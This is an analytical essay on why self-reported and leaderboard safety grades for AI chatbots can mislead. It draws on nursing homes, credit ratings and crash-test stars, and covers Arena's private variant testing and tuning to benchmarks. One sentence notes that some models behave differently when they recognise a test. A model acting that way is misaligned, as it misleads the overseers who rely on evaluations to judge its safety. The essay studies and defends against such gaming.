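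That method can't prove that a particular home lied, since some homes may be better than the model predicts. It also can't catch a bad home whose exaggerated rating is still believable.

Hospital bills provide a more direct check. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) compared nursing homes' own reports with bills to Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covers most nursing-home residents. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) identified 42,864 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 that had put a resident in hospital with a major injury. The homes had not reported 43 per cent of them. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found an even larger gap for agencies that care for patients at home.

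The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported these falls. Suppose two homes each have 100 residents and ten serious falls, but one reports all ten and the other reports four. The second looks more than twice as safe, so a family that relies on the published rates will pick the home that hides its falls or keeps bad records. The inspector general did not establish how much of the under-reporting was deliberate. Homes left out the falls of short-stay residents more often, which could reflect either careless paperwork or concealment.

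The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the nursing home ratings, has replaced some of the data that homes report about themselves with records that are harder to manipulate. Staffing figures now come from payrolls, but the homes still supplied most of the care data when *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* appeared in 2023.

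CMS also changed how it measures nursing homes' use of antipsychotic drugs, which can be dangerous when homes use them to subdue residents. Under the old measure, a home could improve its score by leaving a prescription out of its report or by adding a diagnosis that justified the drug. *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* found both patterns. CMS (2025) announced that it would add insurance claims to the homes' reports, and the new measure entered the star ratings in January 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*.

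CMS found that the new measure was also inaccurate because it counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia who should have been excluded, and planned a correction for April 2026, according to WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*. Data on falls remain a problem too. CMS agreed with two recommendations from the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) for making the data more accurate, but OIG still lists both as unimplemented.

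### How much weight a self-reported grade deserves

Critics of self-reported grades can put their case in four steps:

1. The maker gains from a high grade.
2. The maker picks the tests.
3. Readers can't see what the maker left out.
4. The maker of an unsafe product can therefore publish a high grade almost as easily as the maker of a safe one, so the grade deserves little weight.

A calculation shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose half of all homework chatbots are safe, and their makers give an A to 90 per cent of the safe ones. If 80 per cent of the unsafe ones also get an A, a chatbot with an A has only a 53 per cent chance of being safe, so a parent learns almost nothing from the grade. If only 10 per cent of the unsafe ones can get an A, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

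The evidence from nursing homes supports the first premise. UConn Today reports that homes that stood to gain more money were more likely to inflate their data, though inflators were a fairly small minority. But makers can also lose from a high grade if customers can check it. Epic published a generous range for its first sepsis tool. After outsiders tested the tool, the range for the second version was accurate. Improvement would be a natural reaction to that scrutiny, but one company's record isn't enough to establish that the scrutiny caused it.

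The second premise is usually true, and a company's choice of tests can do damage even when the company acts in good faith, as happened with Epic's billing codes. The premise is weaker when someone else sets the tests. For example, a Chinese provider that tests itself under the national standard's appendix can't leave out a whole risk, although it can still write easy questions.

The third premise varies most. Anyone could have read the Norwegian students' results, yet Workado's advertisements ran from at least November 2022 to June 2024. Publication doesn't help much if customers never look. Epic's fact sheets are harder to get, because readers need access through an institution that has it. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with Epic's staff for the second version's figures. An outsider could use hospital bills to count what was missing from nursing homes' data. There is rarely a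 second record like that for chatbots, because the company usually holds both the test results and the users' conversations.

The argument is therefore strong when a chatbot's maker publishes only a letter grade, but much weaker when the maker publishes a poor result, because it had every reason not to. If the pharmacy assistant's maker admits that the assistant missed 12 of 100 crises, a customer can safely assume that the problem is at least that bad.

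### What makers can do that outsiders can't

Companies have better access to their own applications than outside testers do. The Singaporean insurer's engineers could have seen which passages its chatbot had looked up, but the outside testers could not. A company can also switch off one filter at a time to see which one works, or search real conversations for a hazard that no tester thought of.

Makers can also test their products before anyone gets hurt. The first version of Epic's sepsis tool had been on sale for about three years when the Michigan study appeared. The second version came out in 2022, and the first large outside test at several health systems came in February 2026. Outsiders could hardly have tested the tool before release, and they can't test every build of a chatbot that changes weekly. If makers stopped testing because nobody believed their results, users would be worse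 off.

Makers can also be liable for false claims, but the two American cases suggest that this is a real but mild deterrent. Pieces paid nothing, and none of the nine provisions in Workado's order is a fine for the original advertisements, although each later breach could cost up to $53,088. The law is also less effective against badly designed tests. A regulator can punish a false number, and the FTC acted against a selective one, but a company that runs a bad test honestly and describes it accurately has not deceived anybody.

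### When a company's own grade is informative

A company's own safety grade is informative if an unsafe product would have trouble getting it. The maker of a homework chatbot could make its grade informative by having an outsider approve the list of hazards and the pass marks before testing starts. It would then report the number of tests and failures for each hazard, define what it counted as a failure, and keep all the transcripts.

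An outsider can check a record like that with little work. Suppose the maker ran 10,000 tests and wrongly marked 3 per cent of the transcripts as passes. If the outsider marks 100 randomly chosen transcripts again, there is a 95 per cent chance that the sample will include at least one of those errors. The maker can't prepare for this if it doesn't know which 100 the outsider will draw. Marking transcripts again won't reveal a test that the maker deleted, so the outsider also needs to compare the transcripts with the approved list and repeat some tests in the live app.

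Buyers can do some of the checking themselves. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a prediction tool on real patients without showing staff the alerts. The hospital can then compare the tool's scores with what happened to its own patients, who may differ from the patients in the maker's data.

Self-assessment that someone has confirmed in this way may be better than a shallow outside test. Suppose the homework chatbot misses 1 per cent of crisis disclosures. An independent body that tries 30 disclosures has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no misses, so it would probably give the product a clean result even though it has no reason to flatter it. The maker, with 3,000 tests, would expect to find about 30 misses, which an outsider could confirm in a day or two.

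Nursing homes have the same trade-off. Inspectors are independent, but they come only every 9 to 15 months, at times that homes can often predict. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* quotes a finding by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that inspections often miss serious problems. A home's own reports cover the whole year. If CMS matched them with hospital bills, they would probably be a better guide to falls than an inspector's visit.

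The advantage disappears if the maker's tests don't cover how most people use the product. If all 3,000 tests were typed but most pupils talk to the chatbot, 30 spoken tests by an outsider would be more useful, because typed results can be a poor guide to spoken ones, as they were for Grok.

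## How grades rise without safety improving

Suppose the invented homework chatbot gets a C for safety one year and an A the next. It may have become safer. The grader may have lowered the pass marks, or someone may have falsified the results, as a nursing home does if it deliberately leaves falls out of its reports. The grade could also have risen even though every published result is true, the rules are the same, and the chatbot is about as safe as before.

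Grade inflation is a rise in grades without an equal rise in safety. Fraud or an easier scale can cause it, but an inspector can look for fraud in the records, and readers can allow for an easier scale if they know about it. For example, Moody's and Fitch, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, recalibrated their scales for American municipal bonds in 2010. Beatty, Gillette and colleagues (2019), in *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?*, used this episode because the ratings rose with no change in the borrowers' credit quality. Inflation is harder to spot when nobody has lied or changed the scale.

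New secret questions can show whether the chatbot has improved or has only learnt the old test. If it passes 99 per cent of the old questions but only 90 per cent of the new ones, its A grade is suspect. The new questions may be harder, so the grader should also give both sets to a product whose maker has seen neither.

A grader can check whether its scale has shifted by keeping last year's version of the chatbot and grading it again. If that version got a C last year and gets a B now, the questions have become easier, or the judge or pass marks have become more lenient.

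The most convincing evidence is harm in use, but this evidence arrives slowly and the harm has many causes. American road deaths fell from 1.75 to 1.48 per 100 million miles between 1993 and 2003, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The transport department attributed the fall partly to safer vehicles, but also to seat belts and less drink-driving.

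### Tuning a product to the test

A developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing anything else. If the homework chatbot fails 12 of 300 published questions, its maker can write a special reply for each of the 12, and the score rises from 96 to 100 per cent. A pupil who words a question differently still gets the old answer. Scores can also rise this way by accident, when published questions end up in a model's training data.

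Access to the judge is just as useful to a developer. McGregor and colleagues point out that a developer who builds the judge into the product and blocks every reply the judge would fail will get a perfect score. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 bad replies in 10,000 and the judge catches 90 of them. Using the judge as a filter makes the chatbot safer, but ten bad replies still reach users and the test detects none of them.

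The best-documented case of such pressures is Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score measures how much people like a model, not how safe it is, but companies compete for it much as they might compete for a safety grade.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of a model on the same budget but with different shares of data from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the style of Arena's, the win rate rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent when it made up 70 per cent of the mix. Other tasks showed little benefit. Arena's *Our Response* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair about the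 size of the effect, but a large gain on one test with little elsewhere is the pattern you would expect from tuning to that test.

A maker can also tune one version for the test and release another. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard had been customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that the public could download. A maker seeking a better safety grade could similarly send the grader a version more cautious than the one it releases.

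Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their grades may overstate their safety in use.

### Publishing the best of many tries

A maker can raise a grade without knowing any of the test questions. Suppose it builds ten variants of the chatbot, each with a true pass rate of 96 per cent, and runs 400 tests on each. Their scores will still vary by chance, typically by about one percentage point (the standard error, √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 400)).

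Each measured score is the true score plus an error, so the best of the ten scores is the true score plus the largest of ten errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of the largest, in standard errors, is

∫ z × 10φ(z) × Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54

Here φ(z) is the height of the curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. The factor of 10 is there because any of the ten variants could be the one that lands at z, and Φ(z)⁹ is the chance that the other nine all land lower. The best variant therefore looks about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. The maker can truthfully publish a score of about 97.5 per cent for a product that passes 96 per cent of the time.

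| Equal variants tested | Average boost for the best, in standard errors | Boost with 400 tests each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.2 points |

Pass marks make the problem worse. If the mark is 97 per cent, a single variant has about a 19 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten variants passes is about 87 per cent.

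In practice variants differ, so choosing the best also tends to pick out a better product. If τ (tau) is the spread of the true scores and σ (sigma) is the standard error, the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average,

τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

When the real differences between variants are as large as the differences luck alone would produce, half of the winner's lead is real and half is luck. The grader can remove the half due to luck by giving the winner 400 new tests and ignoring its old score. Pooling the old and new results only halves the error.

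### Private tests on Arena

Singh and colleagues found that companies had used Arena in this way. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. In March 2025 alone, before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March. Companies did not have to publish every score. According to the later conference version of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta made one of its 27 variants public, in second place.

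Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. In an experiment, they submitted two identical copies of one of its models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for another release scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, since their margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company exploits this noise when it publishes the best of many scores.

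The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper reports inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants but about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the spread between the simulated variants was arbitrary, and estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It argued that even this boost fades as new votes arrive, and that any larger gain must come from a better model.

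Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible, since it matches the 2.25 standard errors in the table if one standard error is about five points. But the Cohere copies had wider margins, which suggest a standard error of about ten points. In that case, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points from noise alone. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 52 per cent of votes against the other model, but that lead can still affect the ranking where four models are within 17 points of each other.

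Singh and colleagues also disagree with Arena about whether private testing is fair. They found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew they could run them. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its May 2025 policy, Arena, then called LMArena, marked a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drops the threshold of ten. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score is now preliminary until there are "enough" new votes. A company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

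Companies can still test several variants and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

### Shopping among raters

A maker can also try several graders instead of several variants. Suppose three honest testing firms each have a 20 per cent chance of giving the homework chatbot an undeserved A. If the maker hires all three and publishes the best grade, its chance of an undeserved A rises to 49 per cent. Graders may become more lenient if they know that customers can go elsewhere.

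Credit ratings offer the longest record of this problem. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In the industries where Fitch grew most, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative.

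In one of their calculations, in industries where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Firms' accounts predicted defaults in those industries as well as ever, which suggests that the defaults themselves were not harder to predict.

This is good evidence that competition can weaken ratings, but weaker evidence that issuers shop for them. Moody's and S&P rated nearly every bond that Fitch did, so issuers seldom replaced one agency with another. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition may have reduced the future profits that made a reputation for accuracy worth protecting. An AI company has more freedom to shop than a bond issuer, since no two graders routinely rate every chatbot.

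Who pays for a rating also seems to affect it. S&P charged investors until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and no different afterwards. They rose only for bonds that gave S&P a greater conflict of interest, such as those that would bring in higher fees.

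Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with agencies paid by investors. S&P may therefore have been too strict before 1974. The effect of competition also varies. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that competition weakened the tendency to inflate ratings of government debt. All these studies could check ratings against defaults or market prices, which graders of chatbots mostly can't do.

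Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement for AI audits that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A simpler rule would require makers to disclose every grader they hired.

### A reference point that moves

A relative grade can change even if the product stays the same. On AILuminate, a system that gives bad answers 2 per cent of the time is graded Good if the reference system has the same rate. If MLCommons switched to a reference with a rate of 4.5 per cent, the system's rate would be only 0.44 times the reference's, and its grade would rise to Very Good. A stricter reference is more likely, and one with a rate of 1 per cent would lower the grade to Fair.

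Arena's scores are also relative, because they depend on wins and losses against other models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it listed only 47 as retired. When models disappear, fewer votes connect the remaining models, and a score can drift unnoticed. Arena now publishes a list of the models it retires.

### Crowding at the top

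Grades can also become uninformative because products really have improved. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. In the 1979 model year, fewer than 30 per cent of the cars tested would have earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008). By 2007 the figure was 98 per cent.

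The cars had become better at surviving the same kind of crash, so this was not inflation in the strict sense. But GAO had already warned in 2005 that the stars gave buyers little help in choosing a car and gave carmakers little reason to improve further. Buyers may also have thought a five-star car was exceptional when it was normal.

NHTSA made its safety ratings stricter from the 2011 model year. *New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released* (2010) reports the results for the first 33 models. Only two got five stars overall, and no frontal or side score went up, but another 28 got four stars, so over 90 per cent of the cars were still in the top two grades. *Star Safety Ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish in the breakdown lane* (Kulisch, 2019) reports that 98 per cent of tested vehicles had four or five stars in 2019.

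Crowding of scores near the top makes the other problems worse. If one homework chatbot passes 498 of 500 tests and another passes 496, the gap could easily be luck. A website that ranks them anyway gives both makers a reason to try again until they get 499.

### Low grades in the AI Safety Index

Grades do not always inflate. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, no company got higher than a C+. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four got a lower grade, three got the same grade and only Meta got a higher one.

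The institute grades companies against absolute standards, and it kept 35 of its 37 indicators and most of its expert panel from the previous edition. Companies can ignore its survey, as four did, but they can't choose the panel, withdraw a bad grade or submit several versions for grading.

The index shows that grades don't always drift upwards. Its falling grades don't prove that the companies became less safe, though, because the two new indicators, which cover safety incidents and military work, may have lowered the grade of a company that had changed nothing.

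### Remedies and their costs

Secret questions are the most direct defence against tuning. McGregor and colleagues' scoring system, BenchRisk, includes a measure of how well a benchmark resists wearing out. Each way in which a benchmark can fail starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and the benchmark earns points by reducing either. For example, allowing developers to run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts this, which McGregor and colleagues estimate reduces the likelihood by 70 per cent. The risk therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points.

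AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 on this measure, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles used in competitions, scored 52. None of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28, and six scored zero, mostly because researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. The scores are based on expert judgement, and some of the experts helped to write AILuminate. Five reviewers who scored the same benchmark separately agreed only moderately. McGregor and colleagues also had too few benchmarks to establish that a high score predicts a longer useful life.

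Outsiders can't repeat a secret test or notice that its questions are bad. Chouldechova and colleagues could object to the question about dating apps only because they could read it. A grader can limit this problem by publishing old questions once new ones have replaced them.

Test questions don't stay secret for long, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can record every prompt a tester sends. When Cohere tested three variants on Arena instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Graders therefore have to keep writing new questions, which is expensive if clinicians have to check them, and each new set may be harder or easier than the last.

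Registering tests in advance makes it harder to report only the best of many tries or to shop around for a good grade. Before testing starts, the maker and the grader record which version they will test, how many tests they will run and the pass mark, and commit to publishing the result. A reader who learns that the chatbot was the best of ten can then discount its score. However, makers may test less if every early failure becomes public, and Arena reasonably argues that private tests help companies find their best model. A reasonable compromise is to keep development tests private but base the grade only on new tests of the version on sale.

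Fixed anchors need an old product that still works. Graders can store an open model indefinitely, but once a company switches off an old version of its chatbot, nobody can test it again. Anchors also become less useful with age. For example, a text-only chatbot from 2024 can't show whether a new test of spoken conversations is too easy.

Periodic re-scaling spreads out grades that have crowded together, but it makes new grades hard to compare with old ones. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet warned its readers that they could not compare the old car safety stars with the new ones. Re-scaling also takes time. NHTSA planned to introduce its stricter ratings for the 2010 model year, then postponed them by a year.

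Graders can repair some of the damage by regrading older products on the new scale. In autumn 2026, Arena changed how it scores the reliability with which AI agents use a computer's command line, and many models moved on its leaderboard. Arena explains the change in its *Leaderboard Changelog* and promises to recalculate scores for earlier results. Regrading takes little work when the grader has kept the test records. A grader of chatbots who has kept only the letter grades would have to rerun the old tests on versions that may no longer exist.

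## Which test results should be published

Most of the checks described so far, such as marking a sample of transcripts again, need records that someone outside the company can see. Disclosure of results means publishing what happened in the tests: how many the testers ran for each hazard and how many the application failed. It is different from publishing:

- the methods, such as who judged the answers and what counted as a failure
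- the test questions, meaning the exact prompts and attacks
- incidents, meaning harm or near misses in real use

A company can publish its test methods, results, questions or incident reports without publishing the others. The maker of the invented pharmacy assistant could describe its methods in detail and leave out the 12 crises that the assistant missed. It could also disclose the 12 misses without revealing the test questions. A report about one customer who got a wrong dose would show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

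Some documents discuss safety without giving any test results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the descriptions that developers publish with downloadable models. The safety sections of these descriptions often gave only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests or observed failures.

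### How much companies publish now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the public could find out about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself, rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine had published capability scores.

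The index has eight safety fields for each agent, covering matters such as safeguards, test results and outside testing. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives different figures from the paper for how many were empty:

| Type of agent | Empty safety fields, paper | Empty safety fields, press release |
|---|---|---|
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) | 64% |
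| Business agents | 69 of 104 (66%) | 63% |
| Chat agents | 42 of 96 (44%) | 43% |

The paper and the press release differ on whether browser agents or business agents are worse. No whole number of fields out of 40 comes to 64 per cent, so the press release presumably used a different count. The paper's figures are safer to quote because the paper shows the fractions.

An empty field means that the researchers found no public information, though the company may still have run tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Even a filled field may contain little information. HubSpot, for example, discloses that a security firm tried to break into its agents, but not the firm's methods or findings.

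Companies that make the underlying models also publish more about ability than about risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators of openness. Twelve published test results for their models' abilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM supplied the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the risk tests.

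Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop doesn't prove that companies became much more secretive. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost points, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. But some of the decline does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped publishing how much computing power and energy its training used. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent.

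### Why silence should give a bad product away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of the argument that companies will publish their results even if no law makes them. Suppose five homework chatbots recognise 99, 95, 90, 80 and 60 per cent of crisis disclosures. Parents know these five figures, but not which figure belongs to which chatbot.

1. If no maker publishes its result, parents expect the average, about 85 per cent, from every chatbot.
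2. The makers of the best three chatbots would look better if they published, so they do.
3. Parents now expect 70 per cent from a silent maker, the average of the remaining two. The maker with 80 per cent therefore publishes too.
4. Only the worst chatbot is left, and its maker's silence tells parents its score.

Economists call this unravelling. It depends on three premises: publishing is cheap, readers notice when a maker doesn't publish and draw the right conclusion, and readers can verify what makers do publish.

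### Do readers notice silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the premise about readers in a laboratory game with 324 people. One player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the guesser earned more if it was accurate.

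Players revealed a 4 or a 5 about 95 per cent of the time. The theory predicts that they will reveal a 2 as well, but most hid it. Hiding it was the profitable choice, because guessers tended to guess too high when the other player stayed silent. They underestimated how many players with a 2 or a 3 would reveal it, so they didn't realise how strongly silence suggested a low number.

Players learnt to behave as the theory predicts only in a version of the game where they switched roles and were shown the true number after every round. Parents rarely get such feedback. A family could use a homework chatbot for years without finding out how it responds to a crisis.

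In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona introduced restaurant hygiene grades from A to D and let restaurants choose whether to display them. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a grade online. The county did the inspections, so a lack of verification does not explain the missing grades, and posting a grade presumably cost little.

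Good restaurants can also choose not to post their hygiene grades. The American Economic Association explains that diners may assume the best about a restaurant with excellent reviews and no posted grade. A famous chatbot maker could likewise rely on its reputation and not publish its test results. Parents would then have trouble telling it apart from a maker that has something to hide.

### Cost and verification

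Admitting to failures can be expensive for a company, even though printing a failure rate costs almost nothing. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish tests of ability because these attract customers, while reports of risks could help people sue them. Suppose that publishing a crisis result hurts each of the five makers as much as a drop of 12 percentage points in its score. The maker that scored 80 per cent would gain only 10 points by publishing, so it wouldn't publish. Parents then couldn't tell its chatbot from the one that scored 60 per cent.

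Jin and colleagues cite a theory that sellers may choose not to test their products so that nobody can ask for the results. A law that required companies to publish every test result but didn't require them to test could therefore lead to less testing.

Cost does not explain all of the differences in transparency between companies. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index and xAI scored 14, and Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation results from companies' own choices.

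The premise that readers can verify results is even weaker. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether they included a few basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and measure. For 180 pairs of a model and a test, both the developer and an outsider had published results. On average, the outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of the settings and the developers gave none.

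For 98.2 per cent of such pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. These figures are for models. An application also has filters, account settings and standing instructions, so its maker has more details that it could leave out when publishing results.

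When readers can't verify a score, publishing it no longer separates safe chatbots from unsafe ones, but missing results are still some evidence against a product. How strong that evidence is depends on how many makers of safe products publish. Suppose half of all homework chatbots are safe, and 60 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones have published crisis results. A chatbot without published results then has a 31 per cent chance of being safe. If the shares are 15 and 5 per cent, the chance is 47 per cent, so parents learn almost nothing from missing results. The market for agents, where 25 of 30 publish no internal safety results, looks more like the second case.

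An article on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it may mean when a company doesn't disclose information. A grader can do this by printing "the maker declined to publish" beside a hazard instead of leaving that hazard out. Compulsory publication would go further, but it may not change what people buy or how companies behave. Restaurant grades are the standard example of simple compulsory disclosure, yet *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections, described the evidence that they work as sparse.

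### What companies have good reason to keep secret

Developers can train a model on published questions, so some graders keep theirs secret. Attacks are more dangerous to publish. If a tester printed the wording that got the homework chatbot to advise a 14-year-old on buying drugs, any teenager could paste it in. Even if the developer repaired that chatbot, the same wording might work on another product, as some attacks did in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

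Publishing test results can also expose trade secrets, such as a well-designed filter or a good set of standing instructions that a competitor could copy. Transcripts of real conversations may contain customers' private information.

But these are mostly reasons to withhold questions, attacks and some details of the methods, and they are poor reasons to withhold results. A competitor can't copy anything from a result such as "missed 12 of 100 crises". A failure rate for each hazard could show an attacker where to start, so a grader might combine the figures for a few very dangerous hazards, such as help with making weapons. For most hazards, an attacker could learn as much by trying the product for an afternoon.

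Companies can often describe even sensitive matters in general terms. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

### Publishing more without giving the test away

A grader can publish a random sample of its secret questions, with the product's answers and the judge's marks. If a tenth of the questions are badly designed, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The grader then has to replace the 30 published questions. The sample must be random, because a grader that picks the questions will be tempted to show its best ones.

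When an attack succeeds, the tester should immediately publish that fact, which hazard the attack concerned and how much effort it took, but withhold the wording until the maker has had time to repair the product. The delay needs a fixed limit, such as 90 days, or the maker could keep the attack secret forever by never repairing the product. Even after the delay, the tester may need to leave out some of the wording if it still works on other products. The tester should publish failure rates without delay, because a chatbot can change within weeks and users need the results while they still apply.

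A tester can also prevent anyone from changing a record unnoticed during the delay. On the day of the grade, it publishes a digital fingerprint of the full record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. When readers later receive the record, they can check that it matches the code.

A company could instead give a regulator the full report and the public a summary. California law, for example, provides for confidential audit reports. Sharing the full report this way lets officials read transcripts and attacks that would be unsafe to publish, but it helps the public only if the regulator has staff who can understand the report and the power to act on it. The company should not write the summary, since it could leave out the worst results.

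*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends redaction to protect sensitive details in reports on AI tests. Redacting a report is often better than summarizing it, because readers can see where text was removed and roughly how much, which a summary doesn't show.

### A minimum record for every grade

Some facts should accompany every safety grade, however much else stays secret. Suppose the pharmacy repairs its assistant and has the new version tested. The record might look like this:

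| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 2.5 on the pharmacy's website, customer logged in, leaflet reader on |
| Coverage | Typed English, adults, up to ten turns. No voice, other languages or planted instructions. Full table attached |
| Tests and failures by hazard | Missed crisis referral: 8 of 400. Wrong dosage: 4 of 500. Leak of personal data: 0 of 400. Offensive content: 3 of 1,000 |
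| False refusals | 22 of 500 harmless questions |
| Attacker effort | Two specialists, 16 hours, 600 attempts at 20 goals. They reached one goal, revealing the hidden instructions |
| Judge accuracy | A program marked the answers. Clinicians confirmed all 15 failures on the four hazards and found no missed failures in a random 400 of the 2,285 passes |
| Tests not counted in the grade | 40 crisis tests dropped after a login fault. Two other repaired versions tested and rejected |
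| Funding | The pharmacy paid a fixed fee in advance and could not block publication |
| Date and expiry | Tested 4 to 15 May. Expires after six months, or if the model, standing instructions, filters or tools change |

A reader can use this record to challenge the grade. The assistant passed 98 per cent of the crisis tests that counted, but if it had failed all 40 of the dropped tests, its pass rate would have been 89 per cent, below the pass mark of 95. The pharmacy's insurer could therefore ask to see those 40 transcripts, which it would know about only because the record includes a line about uncounted tests.

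The line about the judge shows how far off the failure count could be. If the program had missed 16 failures among the 2,285 passes, the clinicians' random sample would have had about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The clinicians found none, so the program probably missed no more than about 15, though 15 would double the total number of failures.

Test reports often leave out the circumstances of the testing. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading AI systems by developers and outside testers, and scored from 0 to 2 how fully each report described different aspects of the testing. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Staufer and colleagues also want reports to state what would make the findings out of date, such as further training, a changed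 component or a new use.

A grader could score the record itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, gives one point for each requirement that a report meets and half a point for each that it partly meets. Because such a score measures only reporting, a pharmacy assistant that missed half of all crises could still get a perfect one, so the grader should not average it with the safety score. The grader could instead refuse to issue a grade until every line of the record has an entry, even if the entry is "not tested".

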